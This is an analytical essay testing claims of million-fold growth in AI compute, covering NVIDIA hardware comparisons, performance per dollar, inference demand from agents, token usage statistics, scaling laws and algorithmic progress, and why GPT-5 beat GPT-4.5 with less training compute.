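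The rack is therefore about 21,000 times as fast as the DGX-1. It has nine times as many chips, and the rest of the gain comes from faster chips and shorter numbers. When both machines use 16-bit numbers, the rack runs at 288,000 teraFLOP/s, about 1,700 times as fast as the DGX-1.

Reaching 40 million would take about 1,900 racks containing about 136,000 chips. If each rack drew 140 kilowatts, the figure Infobae gives for the previous generation, the racks would draw about 265 megawatts in total. Companies already run data centers larger than that, so the claim could be true of a real installation. But the claim would then compare a data center with a single computer, even though a customer in 2016 could have bought more than one DGX-1.

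Neither the video nor Mujtaba, who repeats the figure, explains how NVIDIA reached it. The narration lists "seven chips, five rack scale computers", so NVIDIA may have meant a full installation with several kinds of rack. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes one with 40 racks and a speed of 60 exaFLOP/s. That is about 350,000 times as fast as a DGX-1, but NVIDIA's figure is still more than a hundred times larger.

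NVIDIA may also have counted the tokens its systems produce instead of the calculations they perform. In the keynote, Huang said that Blackwell systems produce 35 times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell. Part of each gain comes from faster chips, so multiplying these figures by the rise in chip speed would count that improvement twice. Tokens are also a different quantity from compute, the word used in the narration.

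### The largest AI computers

Tom's Hardware suggested that the London claim could hold for whole systems and pointed to xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips. The arithmetic supports this. At 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, Colossus is about 1.2 million times as fast as a DGX-1 when both use 16-bit numbers. It has 25,000 times as many chips, and each chip is about 47 times as fast.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what AI researchers were using in 2016. Very large computers already existed by then. Pilz and colleagues note that Tianhe-2, a Chinese system from 2013, had 48,000 chips suitable for AI, but they also say that scientists used most of the early large systems for research other than large training runs. Huang's figure is defensible if the DGX-1 represents what an AI laboratory of the time would buy. The growth is far smaller when the largest machines of each period are compared.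 Colossus was only a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading system in 2019, which was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

(A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would make the ratio about six. The figure is probably a slip for 3.5 × 10^18, because Summit's 27,648 V100s at 125 teraFLOP/s each give the lower number.)

Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest AI supercomputers when they began operating. From 2019 to early 2025, speed grew 2.5× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4× to 2.7×. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9× a year and power use 2.0×, so much of the growth came from larger budgets and more electricity. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The trend also excludes several unusually large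 systems from 2017 and 2018, and including them would probably lower the growth rate.

The largest sites have grown faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. That trend rests on only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them at random to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves growth of about 1.4× a year, which would come from chips that do more calculation per watt.

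However, a data center may not operate as a single computer. Growth in the size of the largest data center may also now pause, as Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has also grown 3.3× a year, and it roughly tripled in 2025. That capacity is measured by chips sold, some of which companies have yet to switch on.

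Growth in quarterly additions, 2.5× a year since 2024, appears to be slowing further, but Epoch AI says that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. One supplier can also change the growth rate quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

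| What grew | Period measured | Growth per year | Ten years at that rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 54× |
| 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips | Up to 2025 | 1.62× | 127× |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9,500× |
| Largest AI data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 150,000× |
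| World AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 150,000× |

None of these rates produces a million-fold rise in ten years. Most figures in the last column are projections, because few of the series cover a full decade. Training compute has grown faster, at about 5× a year, partly because training runs have become longer.

### What a dollar buys

Huang's argument about the $7 trillion depends on the same money soon buying a million times as much computing, which would leave little reason to build trillions of dollars' worth of chip factories. But Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, after inflation, grew 1.49× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. At that rate, the same money would buy only 54 times as much computing after a decade, or between 22 and 159 times as much across the interval.

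Progress has also been uneven. Performance per dollar grew just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Comparing NVIDIA's GB300 with the older P100 gives a similar long-run rate. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance, adjusted for number format, but costs about 5.5 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which also works out to 1.49× a year.

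Epoch AI's adjustment does not count shorter numbers as a gain in themselves. A user who can move a model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers without making it worse might get another four-fold gain, bringing the total to about 200-fold in a decade. A million-fold gain would be 5,000 times larger.

The 20-year cost claim comes closer but also falls short. At 1.49× a year, performance per dollar would rise about 2,900-fold in 20 years. PC Gamer compares two NVIDIA gaming cards, a $499 model from 2005 that ran at 6.4 billion FLOP/s and a recent $299 model that runs at 15,100 billion FLOP/s. The newer card offers about 3,900 times as much speed per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. Software or other savings would have to multiply that gain by about 250 to reach a million-fold.

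### Multiplying the gains together

Huang's 2023 explanation gives the fairest test because it includes chips, systems and software, whose gains multiply. In the 2026 keynote, he described a software update that raised the same system's output from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000, a seven-fold gain. The calculation below starts with the P100 in 2016 and makes generous choices throughout.

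| Source of the gain | Factor over ten years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 188 | P100 to Rubin, 16-bit |
| Shorter numbers | 12.5 | Rubin, 16-bit to 4-bit |
| More chips in the leading systems | 110 | 1.6× a year, Pilz and colleagues |
| Better software | 7 | One example from NVIDIA |
| All four multiplied (arithmetic) | 1.8 million | |

So a million-fold gain in ten years is possible on Huang's broadest definition, even without the better algorithms he also listed. On the same basis, the figure of 40 million is 22 times too high.

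The weakest factors are the software and the shorter numbers. The seven-fold gain from software is NVIDIA's own figure for one case, and software for the P100 may not have had as much room to improve. Rubin's top 4-bit speed applies to inference, and Mujtaba lists a 30% lower speed for 4-bit training. Without these two factors, the gain is about 21,000-fold.

NVIDIA's customers paid for the extra chips, so they reflect spending as much as technology. Leaving them out reduces the total growth from 1.8 million-fold to about 16,000-fold. Only the smaller number is relevant to Huang's argument against the $7 trillion, because buying more chips can't reduce the number of chips the world has to buy.

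## Growth in the compute used to run models

Huang's claim about computing demand is bolder than his others because it puts the million-fold rise into two years instead of ten. It also concerns inference more than training. In the March 2026 keynote, he argued that AI had begun to do productive work, which takes far more computation than answering questions. According to NVIDIA's transcript, he said the compute needed for the work had risen about 10,000-fold in two years and usage had "probably" risen 100-fold, and he multiplied the two to get a million.

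Huang introduced the total with "I believe" and then called it "the feeling that we all have". He gave no data for either factor in that passage. He did say that spot prices for chips were soaring, buyers couldn't find GPUs, and AI companies would have earned more with more capacity. Those are signs that demand exceeded supply, but they don't show by how much.

The claim has also varied. In its live updates on the keynote, NVIDIA (2026) quotes him as saying that the increase came "over the last few years". He gave smaller numbers in a May interview transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, saying that an AI that reasons and uses tools needs "like 1,000x more" computation than one that only generates text, and that 100 times as many people want to use it. Together, those numbers imply a 100,000-fold increase, a tenth of the March figure. Because the figure changed so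 much between March and May, it is probably a rough impression rather than a measurement.

### Why a task takes more compute

Running a model takes only two of training's six operations per parameter and token, so

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active parameters and uses about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a 1,000-token answer. An H100 at peak speed could do that much computation in less than a tenth of a second.

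Compute per task can rise because models get larger or because tasks use more tokens. Huang attributes most of the increase to tokens. He said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was only a little larger than earlier models, but that it processed more input text and generated much more text while working out an answer.

Agents add to this by calling a model many times. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads files, writes code, tests it and tries again. At each step, the model has to take account of everything from the earlier steps, as WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) explains.

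Developers rarely publish token counts for whole sessions, but Epoch AI has modelled a single agent request with 262,000 tokens of earlier context and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A coding session that started with no context and added 1,000 tokens at every request would reach 262,000 tokens after 262 requests. The model would go back over 1,000 old tokens at the second request, 2,000 at the third and 261,000 at the last, for a total of about 34 million.

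| Task | Requests | New tokens | Old tokens read again (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750-word chat answer | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Coding session | 262 | 262,000 | 34 million |

The session therefore uses 262 times as many tokens as the chat answer if only new tokens count, and about 34,000 times as many if all tokens count. Huang's factors of 1,000 and 10,000 both fall within that range.

The rise in compute depends on how often the chips have to repeat earlier calculations. They can usually avoid this by caching, which means keeping the results for earlier text in memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes the reuse of earlier text in agent workloads as extremely high. With a cache, the old tokens take up a lot of memory but need much less arithmetic, so compute probably rises by a good deal less than 34,000-fold. But a chip sometimes has to clear a session's cache to make room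 for other users, and it must then recompute the whole context when the session resumes. (WEKA sells memory systems meant to prevent this, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.)

A long agent session could therefore plausibly use 10,000 times as much compute as a short chat, but a 10,000-fold increase in the average is much harder to reach. If one request in a hundred became such a session and the rest stayed the same, average compute per request would rise only about 100-fold.

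Some people do use AI on this scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, based on the prices outside customers pay. Use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000 a day. At $3 per million tokens, the price Huang used as an illustration, $2,400 would buy 800 million tokens, or 800,000 answers of 750 words. For someone who used to ask a chatbot 80 questions a day, that would be a 10,000-fold increase. But these researchers work for a company that builds the agents, and few other people could spend as much.

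### How much usage has grown

Huang's 100-fold rise in usage can't refer to the number of people, although his wording in May implied that it did. Language models already had hundreds of millions of users soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hundred times even 100 million is 10 billion, more than the world's population.

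Requests could have grown that much, because each person can make more of them. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google's Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, while its daily requests rose more than seven-fold, so requests per user roughly tripled. Two years of seven-fold growth would multiply total requests by about 50, half of Huang's factor. User numbers have grown more slowly since May, reaching one billion by October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

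Token totals reflect both of Huang's factors, because they rise when people make more requests and when each request gets longer. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across its products in May 2024 and about 480 trillion a year later. By May 2026 the monthly total was more than 3.2 quadrillion, about a 330-fold increase in two years.

Growth was about 50-fold in the first year and about seven-fold in the second. Some of this growth came from adding AI to products that people already used. AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, passed a billion monthly users within a year. But new users alone can hardly explain why the total more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are weak evidence of real usage.

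A narrower series counts only the tokens that outside customers process by connecting their own software to Google's models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported 7 billion a minute, and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than 10 billion. The rate had reached about 22 billion by Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) and 32 billion by October, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). That is about 4.6-fold growth in a year, far below the thousand-fold a year that Huang's claim requires.

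Even with Google's 330-fold rise in tokens, compute could have grown a million-fold only if each token needed about 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Huang himself said that reasoning had not made models much larger. Compute per token at Google has probably fallen. Pichai expected the company's capital spending in 2026 to be about six times its 2022 level, so new chips can explain only a small part of the 330-fold increase. Google could also have moved chips from other work, run smaller models and reused more cached text.

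### Demand and the chips that exist

World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, as Emberson reports, or about 11-fold in two years. Suppose that demand grew a million-fold over the same period and that the chips of early 2026 were just enough to meet it. Demand in early 2024 would then have used

11 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0011%

of the chips that existed at the time, or about a thousandth of one percent. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Dividing by 11 gives a little under 2 million two years earlier, so the whole world's demand would have fitted on about 20 H100s. OpenAI alone had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023.

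This calculation measures demand in FLOP and assumes that chips were equally efficient in both years. It also assumes that every chip in 2026 was running models for users. If some were training models instead, demand in early 2024 would have been even smaller.

Allowing for better efficiency makes little difference to the estimated growth. A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well it runs agents, because agents' large caches also need a lot of memory and fast connections. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. On this index, an NVIDIA GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger gap than the difference in their arithmetic speeds. Epoch AI's estimate that agentic inference capacity grows 4.6× a year (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×) is based on this index.

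Growth of 4.6× a year would be about 21-fold over two years, so the demand of early 2024 would have fitted on about 40 H100s. A further seven-fold gain from software, like the one Huang described in the keynote, would raise the number of H100s to about 270. The index may also overstate the gain from newer chips, because a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output when Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3.

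| Quantity | Growth in two years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing demand, March version | 1,000,000× | Huang's belief |
| Computing demand, May version | 100,000× | Huang's two factors multiplied |
| Tokens Google processes | 330× | Pichai, May 2024 to May 2026 |
| World capacity for agent requests | 21× | One year's growth, repeated |
| OpenAI's compute | 17× | Epoch AI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
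| World AI computing capacity | 11× | Emberson's yearly rate |

Huang could reply that most of the demand is unmet, which would fit his remarks about companies short of chips. But if running models used 10% of the world's AI chips in early 2024, million-fold growth would bring demand to about 9,000 times the world's capacity in early 2026.

Prices give little sign of that. Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 as of May. A rise that small could balance supply and demand only if it put off all but one in 9,000 of the intended uses. Prices may understate the shortage, since many buyers have long contracts and some sellers ration chips instead of charging more, but probably not by a factor of thousands. NVIDIA's expected sales have also grown much less. In 2025, Huang estimated purchase orders and likely demand for the company's two newest chip generations at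 about $500 billion through 2026. In the 2026 keynote, he raised the estimate to at least $1 trillion through 2027.

The million-fold figure makes more sense as an estimate of how much compute people would use if it were almost free and agents did most of the work. That demand has no clear limit, and nobody can measure it from sales or prices. But the world's chips can run only a limited number of agents. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, an Epoch AI study estimates that nearly 2 billion at most could soon exist, and only if they run on cheap models.

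### Who uses the compute, and for what

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The rest run smaller developers' models, image and biology models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

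Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies like these.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, so its share has been rising. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their compute 4× a year while the total grows 3×. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world adds chips.

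There is much less evidence on how compute is divided between training, experiments and inference. The research firm 451 Research, cited in a WEKA press release, estimates that inference accounts for 34% of spending on AI infrastructure this year and expects that share to reach 46% by 2030. These figures measure spending rather than FLOP, and frontier developers may divide their compute quite differently.

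The formulas for training and inference imply that inference takes a third as many operations per token, so a model has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before inference compute equals training compute. For MAI-Base-1, which trained on about 34 trillion tokens, that would be about 100 trillion. Google processed about that many tokens per day in May 2026, so if they had all gone through one such model without caching, inference would have matched the compute of the final training run in about a day. Google runs many models of different sizes, and the comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final run. Still, it suggests that inference can easily exceed the compute of a final run when a model has this many users.

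Outsiders can estimate the compute used for training more easily than the compute used for inference, because a training run happens once and depends on a few numbers that a developer may disclose. Inference is spread over billions of requests, many models and several companies' data centers. OpenAI's published capacity, for instance, presumably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks that including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Pichai didn't break down Google's token total by model or between new and cached text, so nobody outside the company can convert the total to FLOP.

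### Cheaper tokens, costlier tasks

Tokens have become much cheaper for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than ten-fold between April 2023 and March 2025. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

Longer tasks cancel out part of the saving. The coding session above uses 262 times as many new tokens as the chat answer. If the price per token fell 9-fold a year for two years, or 81-fold, the session would cost about three times as much as the chat answer did two years earlier, plus charges for cached text. A fast enough fall in prices would make the session cheaper than the old chat answer.

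Those price falls apply only to users who accept the same performance, and many switch to newer, more expensive models instead. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. While promoting a cheaper Google model, he estimated that a company processing a trillion tokens a day could save more than $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work to that model, or about $3.40 per million tokens moved.

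So far, spending has risen despite the lower prices. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that total spending on compute, including training, is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

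## What a million-fold rise in compute does for capability

Developers pay for this compute because larger training runs have usually produced better models. Compute is a count of operations, but capability has no natural unit, so a million-fold rise in compute can't be converted into a multiple of capability. Researchers estimate capability mainly from how well a model predicts text and how well it scores on tests.

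### How far the loss falls

Loss measures a model's prediction error on text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 1% chance would have a loss of 4.6. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size and data.

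Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With the best choice of model size for each budget, they found roughly

loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / training compute)^0.05.

A million-fold rise in compute halves the loss (1,000,000^−0.05 ≈ 0.5), and a single doubling lowers it by only 3.4% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966).

This can't go on forever, because language is partly unpredictable. No model can reliably predict which word follows "My favourite colour is". Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at or before about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 used about 24 times that much, so the formulas are no longer a safe guide to frontier models.

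Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the unpredictable part into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other two terms are the avoidable error, which comes from having a limited model and limited data. If developers divide their compute between N and D in the best way, the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.155. A million-fold rise therefore cuts it to about an eighth and leaves the 1.69 untouched.

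The 2022 fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. Its margins of error were suspiciously narrow, since achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got a fixed part of 1.82 and somewhat larger exponents, so a million-fold rise cuts the avoidable error to about a twelfth.

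The table applies all three formulas to a rise in training compute from 10^19 FLOP, about half of what GPT-1 used, to 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. The results are calculated from these formulas, with unrounded exponents for the one by Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Scaling law | Loss at 10^19 FLOP | Loss at 10^25 FLOP | Part that compute can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2.96 | 1.48 | None |
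| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.92 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.93 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

The studies used different text and tokens, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Under the 2022 formula, the probability a model typically gives the right token rises from about 5% to 16%, and unlimited compute would raise it only to 18%. Another million-fold rise in compute, to 10^31 FLOP, would lower the loss by just 0.13.

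A small fall in loss can matter, even though these gains look small for so much compute. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the gap between the loss and its fixed part might be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small drop in that gap could greatly improve quality. They also warned that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in what models can do.

### Why the two laws differ

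Much of the gap between the exponents of 0.05 and 0.155 comes from method. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the refitted version of the 2022 law to simulate the small models in the 2020 study. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and they fitted a curve with no constant term. This gave an exponent of 0.069, or 0.066 with the original 2022 figures, which is close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for a simpler version of their fit.

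The two studies also differed on how developers should use more compute. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

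Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to look for the cause of the disagreement. They reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected it one step at a time. The exponent relating the best model size to compute began at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up period at the start of training. Tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, the value Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to how the 2020 study lowered the learning rate over a run, but correcting that made little difference.

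The 2022 advice works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, for example, trained on about 960 tokens for each active parameter (arithmetic).

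The standard formula is least accurate for such lopsided runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it treats model size and data as independent when they in fact interact. They raised the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power k:

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives the 2022 formula. Allowing other values of k cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on the researchers' own data. On another group's data, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Even small percentage errors matter here, because 5% of a loss of 1.84 is about 0.09, more than half of the avoidable error that remains at 10^25 FLOP under the 2022 formula.

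So the exact figures of an eighth or a twelfth are uncertain, especially far beyond the models used to fit the laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different ranges of compute can have different slopes. In every version, huge increases in compute bring modest reductions in loss.

### Better algorithms as extra compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, so compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is. Researchers account for better methods with effective compute, which is the compute a fixed older method would need to get the same result. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute the older one needs, 10^25 FLOP spent with it counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

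The standard estimate of this gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of text, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counted for more every year. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year.

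The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which works out to an efficiency gain of 1.8× to 5.3× a year. An earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar halving time of nine months. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, so their estimate misses some of the most important recent improvements.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from test scores instead of loss. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

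A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. It measures them against the LSTM, a type of network common before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by only about 7.9-fold. With 10^16 FLOP, progress could be as low as 20-fold. If the compute needed had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the reduction would work out to about 90,000-fold.

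At 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from adopting the 2022 advice on how to balance model size and training data. On this account, most algorithmic progress came from these two changes rather than from steady yearly improvement. It also depended on growth in compute, because the same invention saves more compute in a larger training run.

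### A thousand-fold by 2028

If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. At that rate, a million-fold rise takes 6 ÷ log₁₀(15), or 5.1 years, compared with 8.6 years for compute alone. The low ends of both ranges (4× for compute and 1.8× for algorithms) give 7 years, and the high ends (6× and 5.3×) give 4. Someone who counts better algorithms can therefore claim a million-fold rise several years before someone who counts only FLOP.

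In April 2026, Suleyman forecast "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028, a little over two and a half years later. That would require growth of about 13× a year, slightly below the trend of 15× a year, which would produce a rise of about 1,600-fold over the same period.

The forecast depends on two conditions, though. First, training compute has to keep growing at about its long-run rate. If it grew only 3× a year, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the total increase would be about 400-fold. Second, the forecast has to include gains from better algorithms. Elsewhere in the essay, Suleyman uses "effective compute" to mean the calculations that hardware can actually perform during training. By that definition, which leaves out algorithms, growth of 5× a year would give only about an 80-fold increase by the end of 2028. He probably meant to include algorithms,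 since he cites the eight-month halving time a few paragraphs before the forecast.

### What an index point means

Loss is a poor measure of whether a model can fix a bug or solve a maths problem. Developers test those abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale to track progress over a longer period.

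The method comes from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

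Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rise has been roughly linear, although training compute has grown fivefold each year. The method doesn't force this result, because the fit uses neither release dates nor compute. Among models that don't reason before they answer, the rise was only 6 points a year, so the growth in compute can't explain the whole trend.

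The index appears to show diminishing returns, with each step requiring several times as much compute as the one before. But progress that is linear on the index is exponential when measured by task length. The 2025 study also compared its scores with time horizons, meaning how long a human would take over the tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year on the index, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and an increase of 0.55 corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

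A given gain on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in test scores. A gain of 0.55 works out to a rise from 50% to 63%, or from 95% to 97%, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but from 50% to 90% on one with a slope of 4. Ratios between index scores aren't meaningful either, because the researchers chose an arbitrary zero, the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but that doesn't make GPT-5 1.7 times as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The index therefore can't show whether AI is a million times more capable.

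A single overall score also hides differences between models. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

More training compute does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher in the 2025 study, about a year's progress at the frontier, even though OpenAI released it only six months after GPT-4.5.

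| Model | Estimated capability, Ho and colleagues | Estimated training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| o3 (high setting) | 2.51 | Probably under about 6 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |

Like GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception. It matched Grok 4, which probably used at least about eight times as much training compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing much faster than that, but they didn't always produce the best models.

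Post-training explains most of this. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training is 1% of total compute, tripling it raises the total by 2%, while tripling pre-training nearly triples the total.

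Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million, which would lower the total cost about nine-fold. Epoch AI cautions that the ten-fold saving rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst interviewed by Transformer, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed GPUs to serve users and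 do research.

GPT-5's success shows that a model's training compute is an unreliable guide to its capability when training methods are changing quickly, but it doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments. At the "high" setting, GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering, so part of its advantage comes from extra inference compute.

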